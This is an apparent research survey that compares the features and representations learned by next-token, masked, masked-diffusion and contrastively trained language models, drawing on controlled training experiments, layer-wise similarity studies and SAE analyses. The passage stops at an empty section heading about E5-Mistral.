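If the objective determines which features a model learns, a next-token model should learn different features from an otherwise identical masked model, which is trained to recover hidden words from the text on both sides. Researchers have trained such pairs, but they have mostly compared the models' performance on tasks rather than their features.

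### What each loss lets a model use

For a text of $T$ tokens, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\mathcal M}),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is a random set of positions and $x_{\mathcal M}$ is the text with a placeholder at each of them. Take the sentence "December snow covered the quiet village", with one token per word, and suppose that the masked model has to recover "snow" and "quiet":

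| Word to predict | Words the next-token model can use | Words the masked model can use |
|---|---|---|
| December | None | No prediction |
| snow | December | December, covered, the, village |
| covered | December, snow | No prediction |
| the | December, snow, covered | No prediction |
| quiet | December, snow, covered, the | December, covered, the, village |
| village | December, snow, covered, the, quiet | No prediction |

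To predict "quiet", the masked model can use "village" but not "snow", which is also hidden, while the next-token model can use "snow" but not "village". The masked model also makes fewer predictions. If each word has a 40% chance of being hidden, it makes 2.4 predictions on average for a six-word sentence, compared with six for the next-token model.

### The loss and the attention mask

Masked and next-token models usually also differ in their attention mask, which determines which positions each position can attend to. A next-token model needs a causal mask, which blocks attention to later words, because otherwise it could copy the next word instead of predicting it. Masked models normally have bidirectional attention, because the placeholder already hides the word to be predicted. A difference between the two kinds of model could therefore come from the loss or from the attention mask.

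*On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes bidirectional attention from bidirectional context, which means predicting a word from the text on both sides of it. BERT, Google's masked model from 2018, has both, and GPT has neither. A prefix language model has only bidirectional attention. Words in the opening part of a text can attend to one another in both directions, but the model predicts the rest from left to right. CM3 has only bidirectional context. It moves a hidden passage to the end of the text, so the model still reads from left to right but processes the text on both sides of the gap before filling it.

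The models also make their predictions at different positions. GPT predicts "snow" from the vector at "December", the token before it, while BERT predicts it from the vector at the masked position. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, moved the masked prediction one position to the left to train a single network on both losses. Anyone matching features token by token would have to allow for this one-position difference, especially in the last layers.

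Early comparisons did not separate these factors. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) found in *BERT* that a left-to-right version of their model did worse on every task they tested. But they also kept that version from attending to later tokens during fine-tuning, the further training on each task, because lifting the restriction then made the results worse. The left-to-right model may have done badly because it could not use later tokens during the task, whatever features it had learned.

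### Equal models, equal data

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained Transformers with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Models of the same size shared an architecture and tokenizer, and processed the same texts in the same order. They trained some models with next-token prediction, some with masked prediction (hiding 20, 30, 40 or 50% of tokens), and some with one objective followed by the other.

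They then fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention on twelve datasets, trying six learning rates and five seeds for each. The table gives average scores out of 100, with 40% masking. The two-stage model spent 10,000 steps on next-token prediction and 32,000 on masked prediction, the same total as the others.

| Task type | Next-token, 610M | Masked, 610M | Two-stage, 610M | Next-token, 1B | Masked, 1B |
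|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Finding names in text | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Answering questions from a passage | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Retrieving documents | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

Masked training was clearly better for answering questions and classifying sentences, but made little difference to finding names. One dataset, ReCoRD, accounts for much of the gap in question answering. On ReCoRD, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 0.4 and the masked model scored 39.9. On SQuAD, a more standard test, they scored 69.4 and 77.8. In ReCoRD, the model must fill a gap in a sentence with a name from a passage, which closely resembles masked training.

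The smaller differences are less certain. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained one model per setting, so their confidence intervals reflect variation in fine-tuning but not in the main training. At the largest model size, question answering scored 68.4 with 20% masking, 62.0 with 30% and 70.3 with 40%. The dip at 30% has no obvious explanation, so it may be ordinary variation between runs. If so, gaps of a few points between the objectives could be too, but the gap of more than 20 points in question answering is too large for that.

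### Learning speed and two-stage training

Next-token models learned faster at first. After 2,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter next-token model scored 47.8 on retrieval, compared with 30.6 for the masked model. The masked model had overtaken it by step 20,000.

The number of predictions may explain most of this early lead. With 40% masking, 5,000 masked steps contain as many predictions as 2,000 next-token steps. At those two points, the masked and next-token models scored 72.5 and 73.6 on classification, 89.4 and 89.5 on names, and 27.9 and 26.9 on question answering. On retrieval, the masked model led 54.5 to 47.8. The comparison is rough because the masked model had trained on more text by then, but it gives little reason to think that a model learns more from a next-token prediction than from a masked one.

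Training in two stages, first on next-token prediction and then on masked prediction, made better use of a fixed number of steps. In the longest runs, spending the first quarter of the steps on next-token prediction gave the highest average for all four task types. An even split was less reliable, scoring 59.5 on question answering compared with 62.8 for masked training alone.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also took fully trained next-token models and continued training them with masked prediction. After 12,000 masked steps, such a model scored 63.2 on question answering, compared with 41.5 for a model trained from scratch for the same number of masked steps. The first model had read four and a half times as much text in total. Even so, next-token training must have taught it something that masked training could use, as we would expect if the two objectives need many of the same features.

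### The Ettin pairs

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared the objectives after far more training. Its Ettin collection has a masked and a next-token model at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair have the same data, layers and training recipe, and differ only in loss and attention mask. Most were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest pair on about a third of that.

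They then trained each finished model on the other objective for 50 billion more tokens. These are the results for the models with 400 million parameters:

| Training | Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | Retrieval | Average on generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Next-token | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Next-token, then masked | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
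| Masked, then next-token | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Switching a model from next-token to masked prediction closed about two-thirds of the gap in retrieval but none of the gap on MNLI. Switching from masked to next-token prediction closed less than a fifth of the gap on generative tasks. At 1 billion parameters, the converted masked model scored 52.2 on these tasks, compared with 59.0 for the model trained only on next-token prediction.

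The Ettin results seem to contradict Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, in which continued training succeeded. Weller and colleagues suggest that 100 billion tokens is too little for masked training to catch up, because it computes a loss on only some of the tokens. Both groups used about 50 billion tokens for the second stage, but Weller and colleagues hid 15% of them and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues hid 40%, so the Ettin models made little more than a third as many masked predictions. Those predictions were also few compared with the 2 trillion tokens of earlier training. The Ettin results therefore show that a short conversion is not enough, but a longer one might be.

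### Task scores and features

Comparing two models' scores does not show whether they have the same features, even if the scores are equal. Suppose both models represent negative opinions along one direction, and a classifier averages the vectors of all the words in "The film was not good". The vector for "film" can reflect the later words "not good" in the masked model, but not in a model with causal attention. The causal model's average therefore contains a weaker signal, although both models have the feature.

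Scores also depend on the fine-tuning. On MNLI, the billion-parameter masked model beat its next-token counterpart by 12.5 points in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests but by only 1.9 in Ettin. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 1,000 steps, during which their next-token models also had to adapt to bidirectional attention. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the Ettin models for one to four passes through the data. The Ettin models had also seen more text, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, but a gap that varies this much is a poor measure of what the models learned from the objective.

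Besides differences in accuracy, Weller and colleagues report that masked models picked gender-neutral pronouns for people in various occupations more often than next-token models did. This difference may come partly from the test, because the masked models filled a gap while the next-token models had to assign probabilities to whole sentences.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, likewise study prediction rather than features. They consider models that learn in context from many tasks, each with $N$ examples. The next-token version predicts an example's answer from the earlier examples, and the masked version predicts it from all the others. As the training data grow, the upper bounds they prove on the error shrink at the same rate for both versions. Two models could satisfy the same bound and still differ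 in accuracy, but in experiments on learning simple functions, a masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style one. In-context learning therefore does not seem to require next-token training.

### The missing comparison

A search found no study that used CKA, probes or SAEs to compare masked and next-token models with matched data and architecture. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) summarizes older probing work, which found that early Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 encode surface properties of words in the lower layers, grammar in the middle and meaning higher up. This allows only a rough comparison, because BERT and GPT-2 had different training texts and tokenizers, and models can share this order without having the same features.

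The Ettin models would allow a direct test. Researchers could compare activations at the last word of each text, where both models have access to the same words. They would also need a second seed of each model as a baseline. Theory cannot replace this test, because Nielsen and colleagues' result that equal predictions imply linearly related final vectors assumes that both models predict the same thing from the same context, and the Ettin models don't.

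### Facts learned in one direction

The closest evidence about internal representations comes from the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is the director of B" cannot answer "Who directed B?". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Most facts appeared in the training data in both directions, but 200 appeared only as "A, relation, B". On the reverse questions for those 200, models trained with next-token prediction scored close to 0%, and models trained with masked prediction scored 100%.

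A third model kept causal attention and the next-token loss, but each fact in its input was preceded by a copy with parts hidden. When the copy hid A, the model had to produce A after B, much as CM3 fills its gaps. It scored 99.5% on the reverse questions. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A, both this model and the masked one fell to 0%. Bidirectional attention was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. The models needed training on predicting A from B, so in this case the prediction targets mattered more than the attention mask.

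Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the successful models store a fact once or separately for each direction. They compared MLP activations where the model gives its answer, and found that a fact and its reverse were far apart under both kinds of training. Using a linear probe, they also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. That step looked like one to an unrelated fact in the model with hidden copies, and like one to another fact about the same entity in the masked model.

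The paper concludes that both models store two separate entries, organised differently. The distances between activations are weak evidence for this, because one activation has to produce B and the other A, so we would expect them to differ even if both came from a single stored fact. The paper is also inconsistent about how the organisation differs, in one place attributing the stronger grouping by entity to the model with hidden copies and in another to the masked model. The difference in representations is therefore not well established, although the change in which questions the models can answer is.

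## Diffusion language models against next-token models

Ordinary masked language models train with a fixed share of the tokens hidden. Masked diffusion models train with shares ranging from almost none to all, so they can also generate text starting from only masks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its overall test scores were close to those of Meta's Llama 3 8B, so comparing its features with those of next-token models is not just comparing a poor model with a good one.

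### How masked diffusion works

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask with probability $t$.
3. Predict all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones.
4. Add up the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens and divide by $t$.

If $\mathcal M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\mathcal M}$ the masked text, the loss is

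$$L_{\text{diffusion}}=-\,\mathbb E_{t,\mathcal M}\left[\frac1t\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\mathcal M})\right].$$

The sum is the ordinary masked loss, so diffusion training is masked prediction averaged over all masking rates. Dividing by the masking rate $t$ compensates for the smaller number of predictions at low rates. In the six-word sentence "December snow covered the quiet village", an average of 1.5 words are masked at a rate of 0.25, and each prediction has a weight of 4. At a rate of 0.75, an average of 4.5 words are masked and each prediction has a weight of about 1.33, so the average total weight is six at both rates. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text.

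Minimizing this loss is also equivalent to training the model to predict words in a random order. Suppose we reveal the six words one at a time, and the model predicts each from those already visible. The total loss, averaged over all 720 possible orders, equals the diffusion loss. Next-token prediction uses only the left-to-right order.

Diffusion training therefore includes next-token prediction, but only rarely. When three of the six words are visible, they are the first three in one case out of 20. A perfect diffusion model would still make the same prediction from those three words as a perfect next-token model, and would need the same information to do so. Real models are far from perfect, so they could learn different features.

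To generate text, LLaDA starts with every position masked and predicts all the tokens. It keeps some of the predictions, remasks the rest and repeats the process. When the masking rate falls from $t$ to $s$, it remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions. For six tokens in three steps, it would keep two of six predictions, then two of four, then the last two. One version keeps the predictions with the highest probability.

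### Three models compared layer by layer

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5-7B, a next-token model, and Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and continued with diffusion training. They measured how much each layer changes a token's vector, using the cosine similarity between the vectors at successive layers,

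$$\cos(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})=\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}.$$

If a layer adds an update at right angles to the vector, a similarity of 0.95 means the update is about a third as long as the vector.

In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to 13, then declined, and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, it dropped as early as layers 2 to 6 without such a plateau, and the two models' profiles stayed close through the whole network.

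Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens at the same layer. In the first half of LLaDA, these vectors had a similarity above 0.9, while in Qwen2.5 and Dream they differed much more at every depth. They call this difference from token to token a recency bias, and infer that LLaDA's early layers represent the whole text, while the other two models mainly represent the latest words.

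This evidence is indirect, because neighbouring vectors can also be similar if all the vectors share a large common component. Masked positions start with the same embedding, which could also make their vectors similar, although Dream is also given masked text and doesn't show the pattern. A more direct test would change one word at a time and measure how far the effect spreads through the text.

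A layer that barely changes the vectors may be dispensable. To test this, Goel and colleagues skipped the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and passed the vectors on unchanged. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-Instruct (%) | Dream-base (%) | Dream-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 74 | 80 | 62 |
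| 2 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 51 |
| 4 | 74 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 | 74 | 16 | 3 | 4 |

LLaDA kept 94% of its original accuracy with six layers skipped. Qwen2.5 kept 42% with four skipped and 6% with six. The difference in depth (32 layers in LLaDA, 28 in Qwen2.5) does not explain the gap, because LLaDA lost no accuracy even with seven layers skipped, which is about the same share of its depth as six layers of Qwen2.5.

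The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast. LLaDA kept 68% of its accuracy with six layers skipped when it used a faster decoding method. Qwen2.5's starting accuracy of 62% is also suspiciously low, since its base version scored well above LLaDA on the general tests that Nie, Zhu and colleagues list. The prompts or the answer extraction may not have suited Qwen2.5.

### Other possible causes of the plateau

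Goel and colleagues attribute the plateau to the diffusion objective. But LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizer, depth and attention mask, and any of these could contribute. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as LLaDA. If longer training makes a network use more of its layers, a next-token model with less training might have a plateau too.

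Dream has a diffusion objective, two-way attention and masked input but no plateau, so these three together are not enough to produce a plateau when training starts from Qwen2.5's weights. They could still be enough when training starts from random weights, but LLaDA is the only model in the comparison trained that way. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison of models trained from scratch.

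Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a newer model, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens. It also has 8 billion parameters and started from random weights. If iLLaDA were tested and showed the same plateau as LLaDA, too little training would be a less likely explanation for LLaDA's plateau.

This experiment compares layers within each model, so even a controlled version would not show whether the models share features. Two models could have the same features but compute them at different depths. They could also have matching similarity profiles but different features.

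### What Dream keeps from Qwen2.5

Dream and Qwen2.5 are a better-controlled pair because they share an architecture and tokenizer. Dream's developers changed the loss, the attention mask and the later training data, but the similarity profile stayed nearly the same. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of initialisation, the weights training starts from.

The explanation is plausible because gradient descent changes weights only where a change lowers the loss. Qwen2.5's layers already compute much of what a diffusion model needs, such as which words the tokens form and what those words mean. Moving this computation to other layers would do little to lower the new loss.

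However, the profile would also stay the same if the objective had little influence on it and LLaDA's plateau came from its data or some other difference. Continuing LLaDA's training with next-token prediction would help separate these explanations. If the plateau disappeared, the objective or the attention mask would be the likely cause. If it remained, initialisation or LLaDA's architecture could be responsible.

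Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of layer skipping, but their results do not settle this because they compare Dream's base version with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. With four layers skipped, Dream-base kept 65% of its performance on average over four tests, and Qwen2.5-Instruct kept 43%. Dream-Instruct, the closer counterpart to Qwen2.5-Instruct, kept only 29%.

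Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) examined the computation more directly in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They studied Qwen2.5 and Dream, as well as Llama 2 7B and DiffuLLaMA, a pair made in the same way. For each task, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the strongest 1,000 in each model. They then compared these connections and their average depth, weighted by contribution. The numbers of shared connections below are calculated from the overlap scores they report.

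| Task | Shared by Qwen2.5 and Dream | Average layer | Shared by Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person | About 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | About 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Give a later year | About 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | About 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | About 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | About 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Fill a gap in a text | About 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | About 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

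The first two tasks depend mainly on earlier text, while the last two require the model to satisfy conditions across the whole sequence. On the last two, the important connections moved to much earlier layers in both pairs. The overlap in connections is less consistent, since Dream shares more of them with Qwen2.5 on gap filling than on the name task.

Dream can therefore keep Qwen2.5's similarity profile while changing how it solves some problems. A layer may make updates of the same relative size but compute them from different information. Kong and colleagues do not attribute the changes to the loss alone, because the conversion also changed the data and how the models make predictions. They also did not compare the converted models with ones given further next-token training, and that training might replace many of the connections too.

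Evidence from SAEs likewise suggests that Dream keeps some traits of Qwen2.5 and loses others. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked features for topic, sentiment and style while diffusion models generated text. In Dream, the features strengthened only in the last quarter of generation, whereas in LLaDA about 72% of the increase for sentiment came in the first eighth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream's delay comes from its next-token weights, but the two models also used different numbers of steps and different rules for choosing which predictions to keep.

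### SAE features in diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream, LLaDA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, using the same text collection for all four models and about 16,000 features at each of six layers. For the diffusion models, they trained separate SAEs on masked and visible positions, because activations at a masked position reflect only the context. Automated descriptions of the features could be used to predict which texts would activate them, so diffusion models have interpretable features too.

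Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it sometimes made them better when few features were active at once. This improvement was absent or much weaker in the next-token models. Since Dream started as Qwen2.5, converting it to a diffusion model probably changed its early layers in a way that the similarity profile did not show. The result does not show that the features themselves changed, and the two kinds of model were also scored on different predictions, hidden tokens for the diffusion models and next tokens for the others.

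Wang, Jiang and colleagues did not report matching features between the models. Their SAEs would be a good starting point for this, especially for Dream and Qwen2.5, which divide text into the same tokens. But Dream could have inherited any features it shares with Qwen2.5.

Zhou and colleagues compared features across models and concluded that the training objective matters more than the architecture. Their main evidence comes from MDLM and SEDD, two diffusion models with 124 million parameters each and the same GPT-2 architecture and training text. MDLM uses a masked diffusion loss like LLaDA's, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of texts that differ in one token.

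For each attribute, Zhou and colleagues took the 50 features in each model that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. For each MDLM feature, they then found the most similar direction in SEDD, using raw cosine similarity. The best matches had an average similarity of only 0.079 for sentiment and 0.085 for topic, and Zhou and colleagues describe the two sets of features as nearly orthogonal.

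Raw cosine similarity cannot show whether separately trained models share features. Suppose one model represents sentiment as $(1,0)$ and topic as $(0,1)$, and a second model has the same features rotated by 90 degrees, so that sentiment is $(0,1)$ and topic is $(-1,0)$. The two sentiment directions have a cosine similarity of 0, although the models could compute exactly the same thing. The first model's topic direction also falsely matches the second model's sentiment direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.

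*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that the coordinates of separately trained models need not match. Some normalisation layers restrict which rotations leave a real Transformer's output unchanged, but renumbering the coordinates consistently never affects it. We therefore have to align the two models' spaces before comparing feature directions, or compare when the features are active instead.

The scores for MDLM and SEDD are what we would expect from random directions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$ in size. The best of 50 is higher, at about

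$$\frac{2.25}{\sqrt{768}}\approx0.081.$$

The highest value among the 2,500 pairs should be about 0.13 by chance, and Zhou and colleagues found 0.122 to 0.125. They attribute the small excess over 0.036 to structure that both models learned from the data, but choosing the best of 50 matches is enough to explain it. Two copies of MDLM with different seeds would probably score about the same, in which case this measure could not detect the effect of the objective.

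For models of different widths, Zhou and colleagues instead calculated how strongly each feature promotes each token in the vocabulary, then compared these scores over the roughly 42,000 tokens the models share. The best matches averaged 0.23 for MDLM and Dream, and 0.15 for MDLM and LLaDA. These comparisons are meaningful because the shared tokens provide common coordinates, but they capture only a feature's direct effect on the output.

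The higher scores do not show that a common loss makes features more alike, because the method changed along with the models. The vocabulary scores also need a chance level, which can be found by passing random directions through the same output matrices. Zhou and colleagues report that the average over all pairs was near zero, but random directions also average near zero, and even for them the best score out of 50 is not near zero. Applying the vocabulary method to MDLM and SEDD, which share a tokenizer, would give a fair comparison.

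The words their features promote suggest that the two models may have more in common than the cosines imply. One of MDLM's main features for sports promotes "midfield" and "winger", and one of SEDD's promotes "playoffs" and "jerseys". This is weak evidence, because Zhou and colleagues specifically selected features that distinguish sports from business news.

Other differences between MDLM and SEDD do not depend on coordinates. For example, SEDD spreads the distinction between positive and negative reviews over 2.6 times as many features. The loss could cause this, but so could the seed of the model or the SAE. Both losses are diffusion losses, so comparing the two models cannot show how diffusion differs from next-token prediction.

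### A matched pair of models

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, came closer to a controlled comparison of the two objectives by training a next-token model and a masked diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of TinyStories, with the same width, number of layers, optimizer and number of steps. The next-token model reached its best validation loss at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. Of the 1,000 stories generated by each model, 99.8% of the next-token model's began with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's had a unique five-word opening.

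These results concern training speed and generated text. Vicentino did not compare the models' representations, but he released the checkpoints, so others could do so. Nie, Zhu and colleagues had also trained a matched pair of models with a billion parameters and reported their task scores.

The two models differ in more than the generation method, which Vicentino describes as the only variable. The diffusion model uses two-way attention, and it has 31.6% more parameters, partly because of an extra component that supplies the masking rate. LLaDA works without such a component, so a cleaner experiment could leave it out. The comparison also includes only one seed of each model, so it can't show how much two models would differ from a change of seed alone.

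A third model would help to separate the effect of the loss from that of the attention mask. An ordinary masked model with two-way attention and a fixed masking rate would differ from the diffusion model only in the range and weighting of the masking rates. If these two models shared features that the next-token model lacked, that would suggest the cause was masking or two-way attention, not diffusion in particular.

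The models would also have to be about equally good at the task under study. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* that standard masked diffusion models did not reliably learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, but beat next-token models at Sudoku. A feature could therefore be missing because the model failed to learn the task, even if its loss rewarded the feature.

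Validation losses can't show that a diffusion model and a next-token model are equally good, because the two losses measure different predictions. Researchers could instead compare the models on the last token of each text, hiding only that token from the diffusion model so that both predict it from the same words. They could then train SAEs on several seeds of each model and match features by their activations at the positions where the models make this prediction. If the objective shapes the features, they should match clearly less well between objectives than between seeds of the same model.

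## Contrastive training of text encoders

Next-token, masked and diffusion models all learn by predicting tokens, which could explain the features they share. Developers use contrastive training for text encoders, which represent a whole text as one vector. This training moves the vectors of matched texts closer together and pushes others apart, without predicting any tokens. If contrastively trained encoders learned the same features as next-token models, token prediction could not be necessary for learning those features.

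### Matching texts in a batch

Developers collect matched texts from many sources. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists section titles with their passages, comments with replies, questions with answers, and sentences with translations. A pair can also come from a single text. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) compares two ways of making such pairs. Cropping takes two excerpts from the same text. Dropout runs one excerpt through the network twice, switching off different random parts each time.

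The usual loss, InfoNCE, treats training as a multiple-choice test. For a batch of $n$ pairs with vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, it is

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,b_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(a_i,b_j)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is usually the cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ is a small constant. The formula is the same softmax cross-entropy as in next-token prediction, but the model chooses among the texts in the batch instead of the tokens in a vocabulary.

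Take a batch of three questions with their answers, invented similarities and a temperature of 0.05:

| Question | Similarity to ski answer | Similarity to swimming answer | Similarity to *Hamlet* answer | Probability of correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the ski season? | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| When can I swim in the lake? | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

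The batch's loss is the average of the last column, 0.273. Because the temperature is low, a difference of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The encoder has almost nothing left to learn about *Hamlet*. To lower the loss on the swimming question, it must separate the two answers, and representing the seasons would help.

### Why an ideal contrastive learner reproduces PMI

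Huh and colleagues derive what such a learner represents when its loss is as low as possible. Suppose that one candidate is the true partner of text $a$, drawn with probability $P(b\mid a)$, and that the others are independent draws from $P(b)$. If $b_j$ is the partner, the probability of drawing this set of candidates is

$$P(b_j\mid a)\prod_{k\ne j}P(b_k)=\frac{P(b_j\mid a)}{P(b_j)}\prod_{k}P(b_k).$$

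The product on the right is the same whichever candidate is the partner, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The probability that $b_j$ is the partner is therefore proportional to $r(a,b_j)=P(b_j\mid a)/P(b_j)$. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two texts. For example, if the ratios for three candidates are 3, 1 and 1, an ideal learner gives the first a probability of 3/5.

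Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, which requires

$$\frac{s(a,b)}{\tau}=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c(a).$$

The term $c(a)$ can take any value because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. But if $s$ is an inner product and the same encoder processes both texts, swapping $a$ and $b$ changes neither $s$ nor the PMI. Then $c$ must be the same for every text, so the inner products equal PMI plus a constant, up to a change of scale.

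A complete table of inner products determines a set of vectors up to rotation or reflection. Two ideal learners with the same PMI table would therefore have the same geometry, even if one was a Transformer and the other an LSTM. Huh and colleagues apply this argument to images and text, which would give the same table if both recorded the same events. The argument would also apply to any other objective whose best solution depends on the data only through PMI, as word2vec's does with enough dimensions.

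This is the best theoretical case for different objectives converging, but it does not cover next-token prediction. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simplified model, next-token prediction leads to a table that records only which words can follow a context. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still do not agree on what representations converge to.

### Where real encoders depart from the ideal

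Huh and colleagues assume that every event produces exactly one observation, from which the event can be identified, and they acknowledge that the mathematics holds strictly only when no information is lost. Text violates this assumption because many sentences can describe the same snowfall and a vague sentence can fit many events.

Inner products must also be able to reproduce the PMI table. Huh and colleagues prove that they can if each event occurs with itself often enough and all other associations lie within a narrow range, which shrinks as the number of events grows. They call this condition somewhat strict but expect that convergence does not need an exact match.

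Another assumption is that the wrong candidates are chosen at random. In practice, developers often add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble the right one, as *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes. Some texts then appear as wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and the model learns to place them further away than their PMI implies.

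The most important limitation is that the table describes the pairs the developer chose, not the whole corpus. An encoder trained on question–answer pairs has a different table from one trained on translations, even if all their texts come from the same websites. The choice of pairs is therefore as much a part of the objective as of the data.

With dropout, each text is paired only with itself, so the table contains no information about which different texts are related. Yet Huh and colleagues cite SimCSE, an encoder trained with dropout pairs, as an example of the learners they analyse. González-Márquez and colleagues found that dropout pairs raised the average score of MPNet, a pretrained encoder, from 38.9% to 46.9% on 19 tasks such as retrieval and clustering, while cropping raised it to 51.8%. Because dropout pairs don't link different texts, the gain from them probably depends on the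 pretrained weights and the network's inductive bias.

### Eight encoders before and after one recipe

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tests whether contrastive training makes different encoders respond alike to damaged text. It uses eight pretrained encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and the encoder of T5. Some were pretrained by masked prediction, and others by detecting replaced tokens or predicting tokens in varying orders. All eight then received the same contrastive training on 50,000 pairs of sentences in which one sentence follows from the other.

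The main test used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. An encoder's score was the rank correlation between those ratings and its cosine similarities. Tao and colleagues removed random words or replaced random characters, at rates up to 50%, and recorded what fraction of its original score each encoder kept.

They measured disagreement between encoders with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across encoders divided by the mean. If encoders keep 64% of their scores on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the coefficient is about 3%. The table shows averages over all noise levels.

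| Models | Variation with missing words (%) | Variation with changed characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight encoders before contrastive training | 14.3 | 29.7 |
| The same eight afterwards | 2.8 | 13.0 |
| Nine public contrastive encoders | 2.2 | 14.2 |
| Two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and E5-Mistral | Above 20 | – |

Because Tao and colleagues compared the same encoders before and after training, their results are good evidence that the recipe made the encoders respond more similarly to missing words. The decay rates they fitted to the curves ranged from 2.1 to 9.7 before training and from 1.41 to 1.57 afterwards. They report exactly the same range of 1.41 to 1.57 for the nine public encoders, which would be a remarkable coincidence, so one of the two ranges may be a mistake.

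The experiment does not isolate the contrastive loss, because no encoder was trained on the same pairs with another loss. Training the encoders to predict the human ratings directly would show whether any loss that teaches sentence similarity has the same effect. Part of the early variation could also come from dividing by a low starting score, which exaggerates small differences. Pretrained encoders are poor at judging sentence similarity. In González-Márquez and colleagues' tests, MPNet scored 52.0% on this benchmark before contrastive training and 71.7% after training on crops.

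### Is E5-Mistral an exception?

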